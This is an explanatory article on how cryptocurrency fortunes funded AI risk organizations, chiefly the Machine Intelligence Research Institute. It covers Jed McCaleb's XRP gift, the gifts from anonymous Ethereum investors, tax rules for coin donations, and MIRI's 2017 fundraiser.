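# Cryptocurrency wealth as a funding source for AI risk organizations before 2021

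## AI risk charities, cryptocurrency and how a gift of coins works

Between 2013 and 2020, a small number of people who had grown rich from cryptocurrencies gave part of that wealth to AI risk organizations, which are nonprofits, university centers and programs whose stated purpose is to reduce the danger of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The most frequently mentioned recipient is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000 and called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. The sums were small by the standards of large philanthropy, but MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018), so a gift of $1 million equaled nearly half of its spending for the year.

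### What the organizations did and who paid for them

MIRI aimed to ensure that any AI systems smarter than people would have good effects. Its researchers worked mostly on mathematical questions, such as how a program should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, and how it could safely hand a task to a more capable successor. In 2017 MIRI also began hiring software engineers to run experiments. The other early center, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, concentrated on broad strategy and did limited technical work.

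In 2014 those two did almost all the work in the field, and AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that they spent about $1.75 million between them. It puts spending across the field at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had some program on the subject, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. These numbers are rough. The part for company research teams is based on conversations about how researchers spent their time and an assumed cost of $300,000 per person, and the 2017 forecast was a loose guess. Still, nobody disputes the scale much. MIRI, the largest research group in the field, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

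Much of the money came from people and foundations with no tie to cryptocurrency. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Elon Musk supplied most of it, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

Open Philanthropy then became MIRI's main institutional funder. It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research agenda, and in October 2017 it committed $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the increase to a well-regarded machine learning researcher's praise for one piece of MIRI's work, although the balance of the advisers' opinions still left the funder skeptical. Open Philanthropy now aimed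 to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, so MIRI had to raise the rest elsewhere.

Much of it came from individuals. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists the twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000 since the organization began. They include the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, and a programmer who wrote a widely used video library. Five others are listed as cryptocurrency founders or investors: Jed McCaleb, who helped create Ripple; Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum; and three anonymous holders of Ethereum's currency, one of whom gave only in 2026.

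### Where the coin fortunes came from

A cryptocurrency is a digital currency recorded on a shared ledger. Many computers keep copies of the ledger, which is usually a blockchain, a chain of records that each new batch of transactions extends. Cryptography secures the entries, so the system doesn't need a bank as an intermediary. A holder controls coins through a secret number called a private key. Anyone who learns the key can spend the coins, and a holder who loses the key can no longer access them.

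Three coins are relevant here. Bitcoin, the oldest, started in 2009. XRP is the currency of the Ripple payment network. Ether (ETH) is the currency of Ethereum, a network on which developers can also run programs.

People acquired large holdings in different ways. The Bitcoin network pays new coins to the computers that process its transactions, and in the first years an enthusiast could earn many of them with an ordinary computer. Buying was also cheap, as one bitcoin first reached a dollar in February 2011 (Fortune, 2021). XRP's creators issued the whole supply at the start and kept a share. The Ethereum project set coins aside for its early contributors and sold others to the public in 2014, at 31 cents each according to *Current price of Ethereum for April 22, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026).

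Such wealth ends up concentrated because a price rise multiplies whatever each person already holds. Someone who put $1,000 into the 2014 sale got about 3,200 ether, which was worth roughly $26,000 at the start of 2017 and $4.1 million on 12 January 2018. Few people had bought in the sale, and fewer had kept all their coins until then. Eleven months later the same coins were worth about $275,000, down 93% from the January figure but still 275 times the original stake. This helps to explain how an early holder could live through a crash and still have plenty to give away.

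Coin prices swing widely because a coin pays no dividend and has no productive assets behind it, so its price depends heavily on what the next buyer expects. Hostetler lists investor hype and panic first among the short-term causes. The early markets were also thin, and Fortune warns that it was hard even to identify a single price in those years. In a thin market, multiplying a founder's coins by the day's price overstates what the founder could get by selling them all at once, because the sale would push the price down. Prices still swung sharply once the markets were thicker. *Bitcoin tanks on coronavirus fears* (Morris, 2020) reported that bitcoin fell 23%, XRP 24% and ether more than 30% on the morning of 12 March 2020, as fear of the coronavirus spread. Bitcoin lost 12% within half an hour.

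The table gives prices on the dates relevant to the gifts. Most come from CoinMarketCap's *Historical Snapshot* (2017) and the same website's pages for other days. The 2013 row comes from FXStreet's *Crypto landscape* (2023), which also uses CoinMarketCap's figures. For the end of 2020, the bitcoin price comes from the market data firm Kaiko (2020), and the yearly changes for ether and XRP come from the price tracker CoinGecko.

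| Date | Bitcoin | Ether | XRP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2013 | $726.89 | did not exist | $0.027 | FXStreet |
| 1 January 2017 | $998.33 | $8.17 | $0.0064 | CoinMarketCap |
| 28 May 2017 | $2,155.80 | $170.51 | $0.2296 | CoinMarketCap |
| 1 June 2017 | $2,407.88 | $222.24 | $0.3337 | CoinMarketCap |
| 18 December 2017 | $19,114.22 | $794.64 | $0.7784 | CoinMarketCap |
| 12 January 2018 | $13,980.63 | $1,273.20 | $2.0432 | CoinMarketCap |
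| 16 December 2018 | $3,252.84 | $85.26 | $0.2879 | CoinMarketCap |
| 30 March 2020 | $6,429.84 | $132.90 | not given | CoinMarketCap |
| End of December 2020 | above $28,000 | up 472% over the year | up 14% over the year | Kaiko, CoinGecko |

Cryptocurrencies peaked at different times in the boom of 2017. Bitcoin hit its record of $19,511 on 18 December 2017, according to the Bloomberg figure in *Bitcoin Is Already Having a Bad Year* (Davies, 2018), though CoinMarketCap gives a different figure for that day. By 12 January 2018 bitcoin had dropped by more than a quarter, while ether had risen 60%. XRP peaked at $3.32 on 4 January and fell as low as $2.16 the next day (Davies, 2018, *Bitcoin Rises as Ripple's Allure Fades Among Cryptocurrency Traders*). How rich a donor felt that winter therefore depended on the coin they held and the week.

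The recovery was also uneven. Bitcoin reached new records in December 2020, but XRP gained little that year. That same month, the US securities regulator sued Ripple for failing to register XRP as a security, and many exchanges then stopped listing it.

### From the donor's wallet to the charity's budget

To receive a gift of coins, a charity gives the donor an address, a string of characters that works somewhat like an account number. The donor signs a transaction with their private key and sends it to the network, whose computers add it to the ledger. No bank can reverse the payment, so the gift can be lost if the address is wrong. A charity that does not want to guard its own keys can receive the coins through an exchange or a payment processor.

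Someone then has to value the coins in dollars. The US tax authority, the IRS, uses the fair market value at the date and time the transaction is recorded on the ledger. It accepts a figure from a blockchain explorer, a website that calculates a coin's value at an exact moment from worldwide prices. A thousand ether was worth $170,510 on 28 May 2017 and $222,240 four days later, so two honest accounts of one gift can differ by tens of thousands of dollars if one uses the day of transfer and the other uses the day of an announcement or a sale.

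A donor who wants to deduct $250 or more needs a written acknowledgment from the charity. For a deduction above $5,000, the donor files a form for noncash gifts, which the charity generally signs. The signature confirms that the charity received the coins but does not endorse the donor's valuation. Under the IRS's *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions*, which cover transactions from 2025 onward, the donor also needs a qualified appraisal for any deduction over $5,000. The charity reports the coins on its annual return as a noncash contribution. If it disposes of them within three years, it must report this to the IRS and send the donor a copy of the report.

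The charity then has to decide whether to sell the coins or hold them. Tax has little effect on the choice, because a US charity generally owes no tax on the gain either way. The case for selling at once is that salaries and rent are due in dollars. MIRI (2017) was aiming for a runway of a year and a half, meaning enough reserves to keep operating for that long at its planned rate of spending. A charity can't safely promise a new researcher a job if those reserves may lose half their value within months.

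The case for holding is that the price may rise. If a charity received $100,000 of ether on 28 May 2017 and held it, the gift was worth about $747,000 on 12 January 2018 but only $50,000 by 16 December 2018. In hindsight, the charity should have held for seven months and then sold, but nobody could have recommended that with confidence at the time.

A charity with many cryptocurrency donors has a further, especially strong reason to sell. Its future gifts already depend on coin prices. If it keeps its reserves in coins too, a crash shrinks them in the same months in which donors feel poorer and stop giving. A large sale can move a thin market, so a charity that receives a very large gift of a small coin might reasonably sell in stages. But selling a few hundred thousand dollars of bitcoin or ether in 2017 was very unlikely to move the price much, because both traded in the hundreds of millions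 of dollars a day. A donor who expects the price to rise can also keep the coins and give them later, so that the charity doesn't have to bear the risk.

### Why US donors give the coins themselves

American tax law gives people whose coins have risen in price a strong reason to donate them without selling them first. The rule dates to March 2014, when the IRS issued Notice 2014-21, its first guidance on virtual currencies. Until then, the Journal of Accountancy (2014) noted, it had been unclear whether they counted as currency or property. The notice, which Tax Notes reproduces in *IRS Issues Guidance on Application of Tax Principles to Virtual Currency Transactions* (2014), settled that they are property.

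A person who sells property for more than it cost owes tax on the capital gain, which is the sale price minus the cost, but a person who gives the property to a qualifying charity has no gain to report. A donor who has held coins for more than a year can also generally deduct their full market value from taxable income, including the untaxed growth. For coins held a year or less, the deduction is limited to the purchase cost or the market value, whichever is lower.

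The IRS explained how this applies to coin donations only later. According to the law firm Proskauer, it published a list of questions and answers in October 2019 and added two on the duties of charities that December. Donors in 2017 had only the notice and the ordinary rules for gifts of property to work from, and donors in 2013 had no official guidance.

Suppose two donors each own coins worth $100,000 that they bought years ago for $1,000. One sells the coins, pays capital gains tax and donates the rest. The other gives the coins directly to the charity. Assume the capital gains tax rate is 20%, each dollar of deduction saves the donor 37 cents of income tax, and no state tax applies.

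| | Sells, then gives the rest | Gives the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable gain | $99,000 | $0 |
| Capital gains tax | $19,800 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $80,200 | $100,000 |
| Donor deducts | $80,200 | $100,000 |
| Income tax saved | $29,674 | $37,000 |

Both donors give up the same coins, but by not selling them first, the second gets $19,800 more to the charity and keeps $7,326 more. The combined $27,126 is tax the Treasury doesn't collect.

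The advantage grows the less the donor paid for the coins, so it suits early holders well. If the coins had cost $90,000, the capital gains tax would have been $2,000 and the choice would hardly matter. If the second donor had owned them for only six months, the deduction would have been $1,000 instead of $100,000. US law also caps charitable deductions at a share of the donor's income, so a founder with a large holding of coins and a small salary may not be able to use the whole deduction soon, but would still avoid the capital gains tax.

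Coin gifts follow the same rules as other noncash gifts of property, as National Law Review explains. The tax calculation is much the same for an early employee who got shares cheaply in a company that later succeeded. The deduction is worth nothing to a person who owes no US tax. MIRI's largest coin gift of 2017, about $1.01 million in ether, came from a donor outside the United States.

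## Jed McCaleb's XRP gift to MIRI, 2013–2014

In late 2013 Jed McCaleb, a programmer who had helped create the Ripple payment network, gave MIRI XRP worth $525,000 at that day's exchange rate. At that valuation it was the largest single donation MIRI had received. MIRI sold about a quarter of the coins by the end of March 2014 and apparently most of the rest by the end of that year. Three years later XRP briefly traded at more than a hundred times its price in the winter of 2013–2014.

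### The donor and his coins

Before Ripple, McCaleb created the file-sharing network eDonkey2000 and turned a website for swapping *Magic: The Gathering* cards into Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, which he sold in 2011. He left his main role at Ripple Labs, the company that oversaw XRP, in July 2013 but was still a director when he made the gift, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. He later co-founded Stellar, another payment network, where he is chief architect, according to Astera's *Jed McCaleb*.

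McCaleb, not Ripple Labs, made the gift. The two are easy to confuse because both held large amounts of XRP and because people use "Ripple" for the network, the company and the coin. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) describes a second, smaller gift from McCaleb as made "in Ripple", meaning in XRP.

MIRI already accepted bitcoin donations, and late in 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, decided to accept XRP too. He asked McCaleb for technical advice, and McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP, which led to the first gift. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that he hadn't known until then that McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research.

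The earlier bitcoin gifts left little trace. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits one donor, Marius van Voorden, with $71,461 "via Bitcoin", but gives no date.

MIRI counts McCaleb's gift as a 2013 donation of about $525,000. CoinDesk rounded the amount to $500,000 in January 2014, and IQ.wiki's *Jed McCaleb*, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia entry, dates the gift to 2014. MIRI's version is the better one to use because MIRI received the coins and had to account for them.

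### How much it mattered to MIRI

MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) breaks down its fundraising from March 2013 through February 2014, a period that avoids splitting a winter campaign across two years. The shares in the table are calculated from the review's rounded amounts.

| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $525,000 | 32% |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 | 15% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 | 6% |
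| Other individuals and corporate matching | $690,000 | 42% |
| Donated goods or services from one company | $89,000 | 5% |
| Shopping and credit card programs | $5,000 | under 1% |
| Total | $1,659,000 | 100% |

So one new donor supplied about a third of the year's contributions, twice as much as Thiel. The share looks larger by calendar year. MIRI reported $1,329,419 in contributions on its 2013 tax return, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and $525,000 would be 39% of that if the return used the same valuation. MIRI spent $702,093 in 2013, so at the $525,000 valuation the coins could have paid for about nine months of its work.

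MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and wanted the money to hire more. Its main interest was what it then called Friendly AI, meaning AI that stays safe for people as it improves itself. That January, MIRI announced that McCaleb's gift and a successful winter fundraiser should let it hire "the beginnings of a full-time Friendly AI research team" that year.

MIRI hired two researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in April 2014, and a third joined in March 2015. Muehlhauser wrote in the *2014 review* that McCaleb's donation had let the research program move forward faster than he had planned. MIRI pooled its donations, so it's hard to say how much of this the XRP paid for, but the timing is consistent with Muehlhauser's account, and he was in a position to know. Soares had become MIRI's executive director by October 2015, when he signed its tax return.

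Money was one limit on the program, but Muehlhauser judged that it had grown less in 2014 than he had hoped mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts.

### How MIRI sold the coins

MIRI quickly concluded that it had more XRP than made sense in a diversified portfolio. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a copy of the 2014 tax return, lists total assets of $1,786,783 at the start of that year. More than a quarter of this, $512,105, was in "other securities", the category in which MIRI listed its bitcoin a year later. If most of that was XRP, MIRI held a large share of its assets in a single volatile coin.

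Muehlhauser said MIRI planned to convert some XRP into dollars and bitcoin through the Ripple network, keep "a significant chunk" as an investment, and sell some to its supporters. In January 2014 MIRI made the offer on its blog, presenting investment in XRP as a way to help MIRI. It explained what XRP was for, linked to a page for opening a Ripple wallet, and asked buyers to email a member of staff. It said it was selling XRP to shrink its holding and bring new users to Ripple.

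By selling privately, MIRI avoided pushing down the price in a thin market. But it also invited its supporters to take on a risk it had just judged too big for itself. MIRI was open about this, and spending a few hundred dollars on XRP can be reasonable for an individual even if holding a large amount is reckless for a small charity. Supporters who bought at the January price of about two cents and held their coins had lost about two-thirds of their money by the start of 2017. A year later, the coins were worth far more than they had paid.

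By 27 March 2014 MIRI had raised about $227,000 by selling about 25% of its XRP. Dividing the proceeds by the share sold gives a value for the whole holding at those prices:

$227,000 ÷ 0.25 = $908,000

This is 73% more than the valuation on the day of the gift. XRP rose sharply soon after McCaleb donated it and still traded above the donation-day price in late March. The result is sensitive to rounding, though. The whole gift would have been worth about $1.03 million if MIRI had sold 22% of the coins, and about $810,000 if it had sold 28%.

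MIRI could not count on selling the remaining three-quarters of the XRP at the same average price. It concluded more cautiously that it was "quite plausible" it would end up with $525,000 or more. That required another $298,000, which the remaining coins could bring in even if they sold for less than half the average price so far.

### What the rest probably fetched

MIRI's financial statements are the natural source for the gift's final total, but they were unaudited in the relevant years. MIRI lists accountant's reviews for 2013, 2014 and 2015 and its first auditor's report for 2016. In a review, an accountant questions managers and looks for implausible figures, but does not test the underlying records as an auditor would.

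MIRI's tax returns suggest that it disposed of coins with a book value of roughly $603,000 in 2014. Its "other securities" fell from $512,105 to $13,996 that year. It also received one noncash gift, worth $104,822, which is almost certainly the second McCaleb gift that the *2014 review* puts at about $105,000. The estimate is the opening balance plus this gift, minus the closing balance.

MIRI also reported selling securities of all kinds for $871,600 that year, $129,329 less than their book value. The loss very likely came from cryptocurrency. MIRI's other investments did well in 2014, with about $97,000 in gains, interest and dividends by MIRI's own count, which left the coins out because they were so volatile. If the coins account for the whole loss, they brought in about $474,000:

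$603,000 − $129,000 = $474,000

That would cover most of both gifts, including whatever part of the $227,000 MIRI had raised since New Year. It is a little under 80% of the book value, and it makes the hoped-for $525,000 from the first gift alone look doubtful. But the estimate could easily be off by $100,000. The return does not split the sales by asset, some of the "other securities" may have been bitcoin, and any XRP MIRI sold before the end of 2013 would add to the total.

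The evidence on timing is firmer. The balance at the end of 2014 was $13,996, so MIRI could have held almost no XRP by then. MIRI had also sold the second gift by March 2015, and its 2015 return, which Siviq also reproduces, lists $20,079 of bitcoin as the only "other security." So the "significant chunk" that Muehlhauser had meant to keep as an investment was probably gone within a year.

### What holding would have brought

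MIRI's reports on the gift did not include the number of coins, which is needed to work out what MIRI gave up. CoinDesk put the price of XRP near $0.02 in January 2014, and at about that price $525,000 would have bought roughly 25 million XRP.

McCaleb may well have given more than the 25 million XRP assumed in the table, so its values may be too low. XRP had already risen by January, so he probably gave the coins when they were cheaper, and a gift worth $525,000 would have required more of them. If MIRI sold at about $0.02 on average in March, a holding worth $908,000 would have been about 45 million coins.

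Most of the prices are the CoinMarketCap and FXStreet figures given earlier, and the peak is the one Davies reported. The last price, about $1.43, appeared on the page for *XRP Founder, Who Is at Odds with Ripple* (2026), from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

| Date | Price of XRP | Value of 25 million XRP |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2013 | $0.027 | $675,000 |
| 1 January 2017 | $0.0064 | $160,000 |
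| 28 May 2017 | $0.2296 | $5.7 million |
| 18 December 2017 | $0.7784 | $19.5 million |
| 4 January 2018, the peak | $3.32 | $83 million |
| 12 January 2018 | $2.0432 | $51 million |
| 16 December 2018 | $0.2879 | $7.2 million |
| Spring 2026 | $1.43 | $36 million |

At XRP's peak price, the coins would have been worth $83 million, enough to fund MIRI for 39 years at its 2017 rate of spending. The three-quarters that MIRI still held in March 2014 would have been worth $62 million.

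I don't think these startling numbers show that the sale was a terrible mistake, although one common defense of the sale is weaker than it looks.

The defense that nobody could have known when XRP would peak is true, and the price more than quadrupled in the last 17 days before the peak. But MIRI didn't need to sell at the peak. On every date in the table from May 2017 onward, the coins were worth at least ten times what McCaleb gave. A charity that had resolved to sell once its coins reached ten times the value of the original gift would have sold by late May 2017, for about $5 million. By missing the peak, MIRI could have made far less than $83 million and still made much more than it actually received.

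Holding the coins through the three years before that would have been harder. At the start of 2017 the 25 million coins were worth $160,000, down 70% from the day of the gift. To collect the later gains, MIRI would have had to decide each year not to sell while its largest donation lost most of its value, with no sign that it would recover. For most of that time the decision would have looked foolish. Many assets that fall 70% never recover, and people make this sort of calculation about XRP only because it did.

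MIRI also had people to pay. Its salaries and benefits came to $496,830 in 2014, so the $227,000 from the first sales was worth more than five months of payroll. Without it MIRI might have put off the April hires, or made them and hoped that other donors would cover the cost. Money for a second and third researcher was worth far more to an organization that had one than the same sum would be to a larger MIRI later on. (Not a hundred times more, admittedly. But nobody was offering MIRI a hundredfold return in 2014. They were offering it a coin that might go to zero.)

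Thin markets also complicate the comparison, mainly for the early period. In 2014 MIRI could not count on selling hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of XRP at the quoted price whenever it needed cash. The problem was larger for major holders such as McCaleb. According to IQ.wiki, he took eight years to sell his own XRP, finishing in July 2022, under an agreement meant to keep his sales from disturbing the price. By January 2018 the market was much deeper, and MIRI could probably have sold 25 million coins over days or weeks, though at falling prices.

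MIRI could reasonably have sold nearly all of the XRP and kept a small stake, which would have been close to Muehlhauser's stated plan. Five percent of the gift was worth about $26,000 in 2013, a sum that MIRI could afford to lose. On 12 January 2018, eight days after the peak, those 1.25 million coins would have been worth $2.6 million, more than MIRI spent in all of 2017. The case for keeping a small stake did not depend on predicting the price, because the stake could lose no more than its original value but could gain many times that. If MIRI made a mistake, it was probably in selling the last few percent, though this is much easier to see now than it was in 2014.

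### McCaleb's later giving

MIRI credits McCaleb with a total of $773,137 on its April 2026 donor list. The two XRP gifts account for about $630,000 of this. The remaining $143,000 may include matching funds, which MIRI adds to a donor's total. MIRI's July 2024 list already included that amount in his total.

McCaleb has since put far larger sums into building AI. Besides giving to OpenAI, he founded the nonprofit Astera Institute, which led a $200 million investment round in the AI company Imbue (Threshold, *AI research lab Imbue nabs $200 million to build AI ‘agents’*). In February 2026 he committed more than $1 billion of Astera's resources over the coming decade to general-purpose AI modeled on the brain, partly because he thinks such systems could be easier to align with human values than today's leading designs (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI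 effort*).

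## Two anonymous Ethereum investors and MIRI, 2017–2018

Three years after McCaleb's XRP donation, MIRI began to receive gifts from people who had become rich from Ethereum. Two of them, whom MIRI does not name, gave about $1 million each in 2017 and 2018. In 2021, one of the two donated tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, by far the largest donation it had received. MIRI's own pages are inconsistent about which of the two made this donation.

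### The surprise gift of May 2017

On 30 May 2017 an Ethereum investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) describes the gift as a surprise, so MIRI could not have budgeted for it. It was MIRI's largest donation up to then, nearly twice the size of McCaleb's first XRP gift.

The gift was worth roughly 5,000 ether at that week's prices. That much ether had been worth about $41,000 on New Year's Day, so almost all of its value came from price increases over less than five months. Ether kept rising after the gift and reached $400 in June, according to the NZ Herald. By mid-January 2018, the same amount would have been worth about $6.4 million.

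### How a Canadian gave $1.02 million to a Californian charity

In September 2018 MIRI announced a $1.02 million donation from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who was based in Canada. The money came through a fund for Canadian MIRI supporters at RC Forward, a donation platform that the effective altruism nonprofit Rethink Charity had launched in autumn 2017. Rethink Charity gives the amount as C$1,334,505.68, which agrees with MIRI's figure when converted to US dollars.

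The donor needed a platform because Canadians get no tax benefit from giving directly to an American charity unless they have income from US sources. MIRI could have tried to register as a charity in Canada, but Rethink Charity warned that registration can easily take over a year (RC Forward's took 15 months) and that the yearly legal and accounting work would cost many charities more than the platform did.

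The platform works in three steps:

1. The donor gives to the CHIMP Foundation, a registered Canadian charity. Legally this is the donation, which is why the donor gets a tax receipt, as Charitable Impact, the foundation's giving service, explains.
2. The foundation holds the money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which it makes grants on a donor's recommendation.
3. The foundation makes a grant to the American charity.

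The organizations that handled the cross-border step charged 4% on the first C$200,000 of the year and 0.5% on anything above that. If the MIRI gift had been the only one that year, the fee would have been about C$13,700, or about 1% of the gift. Rethink Charity paid these fees from its own budget, so they did not reduce what MIRI received.

One reader of Rethink Charity's account doubted that the arrangement was legal. The reader objected that Canadian law lets a charity spend money only on its own activities or on gifts to "qualified donees", and that a grant to an American charity seemed to be neither. Rethink Charity replied that the tax treaty between the two countries makes American charities qualified donees. It quoted a treaty article that treats gifts by a resident of Canada to such charities as gifts to a registered charity. Rethink Charity's reading is plausible, since a Canadian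 foundation is a resident of Canada, but the exchange did not settle the question.

A donor who uses such a route also depends on the intermediaries. Years after MIRI received its $1.02 million, RC Forward had delays paying out donations made from the last quarter of 2022 onward, and it stopped taking new ones for most projects. It attributed the trouble to events in Canada outside its control.

### Giving after the peak

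The Canadian gift was made earlier than the September announcement suggests. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018) already lists it as "recently processed". RC Forward normally paid charities once a quarter, and in 2018 the payments took another eight weeks on average. So the donor may well have given the coins in the first three months of the year, when ether had just begun to fall from its January high.

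The same donor's next gift is better evidence that falling prices did not stop them. They gave C$1,576,358.59, also in cryptocurrency, for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The platform's running total rose from about C$2 million in June to C$3.6 million by the time of Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 09/2018* (2018). The malaria gift accounts for nearly all of that increase, so it went through that summer, well after prices began to drop.

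Early holders could still be rich after prices fell, so it isn't surprising that one of them kept giving, but smaller donors seem to have behaved differently. Cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6% of the $951,817 that MIRI raised in its campaign at the end of 2018, or roughly $57,000. The Canadian gift was about 18 times that amount. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) links the low share to lower coin prices.

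Tax receipts may also explain the timing. The fund for Canadian MIRI supporters was new, and a donor who decided to give during the boom may have been waiting for a way to do so that earned a receipt.

### Which investor came back in 2021?

The 2021 gift was 3,001 MKR. Holders of these tokens vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a stablecoin, a coin designed to keep a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829.

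MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, published that May, identifies the donor as the investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. MIRI's current transparency page contradicts this, crediting one anonymous Ethereum investor with gifts "in 2018 and 2021" and "a different" one with the 2017 gift. The page had the same attribution in November 2024.

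The 2018 announcement describes the 2017 and 2018 donors as two different people. Both versions agree with that and conflict only over which donor returned, so the announcement doesn't show which is correct. Either version could easily be a mistake, because the two gifts were only about $10,000 apart and MIRI described both donors in nearly the same words.

The transparency page is somewhat more likely to be right, though the question remains open. It is the later source, and MIRI has revised the list since 2024 without changing the attribution (though a mistake can survive many revisions). The list also ranks donors with published totals from largest to smallest, and it places the 2017 investor above the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gave $1,101,000. If MIRI ranked the investor by the same rule, it credits that person with at least $90,000 beyond the gift of May 2017. That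 would be weak evidence that somebody compiled the list from donor records rather than from memory.

The answer hardly affects MIRI's accounts, because the returning donor's total is about $16.6 million either way, but it does affect what is publicly known about the donor. If the transparency page is right, MIRI's largest donor was based in Canada in 2018 and gave more to malaria nets that year than to AI risk. If the 2021 announcement is right, the public knows almost nothing about the donor except which coins they held.

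### Spreading $15.6 million over five years

The MKR donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 through 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compares the arrangement to a multi-year grant.

MIRI's accounts closely match the schedule. The balances in the table are the time-restricted money MIRI still held at the end of each year. The balances and the spending figures from 2022 onward come from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) and *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*. The 2021 spending figure comes from the tax data that ProPublica publishes.

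| Year | Most MIRI could spend from the gift | Time-restricted balance at year's end | MIRI's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,500,000 | not given | $6.81 million |
| 2022 | $2,500,000 | $11,085,297 | $5.36 million |
| 2023 | $2,500,000 | $8,585,297 | $7.10 million |
| 2024 | $2,500,000 | $6,085,297 | $6.48 million |
| 2025 | $5,592,829 | $0 | $7.66 million |

The balance falls by exactly $2.5 million a year, but until 2025 it is always $492,468 higher than the sale proceeds would imply, probably because MIRI records donated coins at their value on the day of the gift. If the tokens were worth $16,085,297 that day, every balance in the table fits, and the tokens lost about 3% of their value before MIRI sold them. MIRI reported a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets in its 2021 tax return, which is close to the $492,468 difference.

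The 3% loss was a small cost for getting out of a volatile token. MIRI had taken most of a year to sell McCaleb's XRP, but it had sold all of the MKR by the time it announced the gift, so the reserve no longer depended on MKR's price.

Because MIRI already had the whole sum, it could plan around it and did not have to please anyone to get the portion for 2024. The donor could also have spread the money out by keeping the tokens and giving some each year, but then the size of each later gift would have depended on the price of MKR, and the donor could have changed their mind. The yearly limit equaled between 35% and 47% of MIRI's spending from 2021 through 2024. The money was especially useful toward the end, as new contributions fell from $1.6 million in 2022 to $0.6 million in 2024.

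The gift's terms limited MIRI's flexibility. If MIRI had found an urgent use for $10 million in 2022, it could have drawn only $2.5 million from the gift.

### What anonymity protects and what it hides

These donors were anonymous to the public but not to everyone. MIRI recognized the 2021 donor as a returning supporter, and someone in Canada had to know the donor's name to issue a tax receipt.

Cryptocurrency holders have good reasons to stay anonymous. If the donor of a seven-figure coin gift is named, thieves learn whose private key is worth stealing. A known donor can also expect many requests from other charities. Hiding one's name was also normal among these investors, and in 2017 the NZ Herald described pseudonymity as a big part of the market's allure.

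Anonymity has hurt people elsewhere in the crypto industry. Yaffe-Bellany's *Millions for crypto startups, no real names necessary* describes Wonderland, a project whose investors trusted its treasury to a manager they knew only as 0xSifu. He turned out to have served 18 months in prison for fraud, and the project's token crashed overnight. A charity with an anonymous donor runs a smaller risk because it receives money instead of handing it over, but it could still find that a gift came from a tainted fortune. No public evidence suggests this about either of MIRI's investors, but outsiders can't check without knowing who they are.

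The investors' motives are nearly as hard to check. The best clue is the malaria gift, which suggests that the Canadian investor cared about effective altruism's causes in general, not only AI. There is no similar clue for the 2017 investor.

Conflicts of interest are even harder to check. MIRI has a policy on them, but an outsider can't tell whether a donor owned part of an AI company or did business with a member of MIRI's board, and has to trust that MIRI asked.

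MIRI announced the amounts, so outsiders can learn more about how concentrated the funding was, though the information is spread across several pages. The MKR gift made up about 60% of the $25.8 million in contributions MIRI reported for 2021. MIRI's Top Contributors page lists only donors who "wish to be recognized", so it omits the person who gave about $16.6 million and puts Open Philanthropy first, with $15.9 million. Donor counts can also mislead. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) estimates that about 350 people gave to that campaign, but it counts all anonymous donors as one to simplify record-keeping.

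## MIRI's December 2017 fundraiser and Vitalik Buterin's ether

The anonymous investor gave MIRI ether in May 2017, outside any fundraising campaign. The next large cryptocurrency gifts came during MIRI's annual fundraiser in December 2017, when bitcoin hit a record price. MIRI raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest of its three targets and by far its best campaign up to then. (Its January newsletter lists 341 donors, probably an earlier count, as some December gifts were still arriving.) About two-thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin made the largest gift, worth about $764,000.

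### What the three targets were for

MIRI (2017) opened the campaign on 1 December with a post describing its plan to hire around ten new research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It expected its budget to grow from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. Because a bigger payroll is harder to cover if donations fall, MIRI had lengthened its target runway from one year to a year and a half.

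| Target | What it was to pay for |
|---|---|
| $625,000 | The hiring planned for 2018, with growth likely to slow or stop in 2019 |
| $850,000 | The full two-year plan, which would roughly double the number of research staff |
| $1,250,000 | The same runway even if hiring went much faster than planned, and higher salaries for the best candidates where needed |

The targets were small relative to the budgets because the campaign was only one source of income. MIRI had reserves, and Open Philanthropy was due to pay it another $1.25 million in 2018. MIRI assumed that the campaign would bring in about a third of all the other donations it received before the start of 2019.

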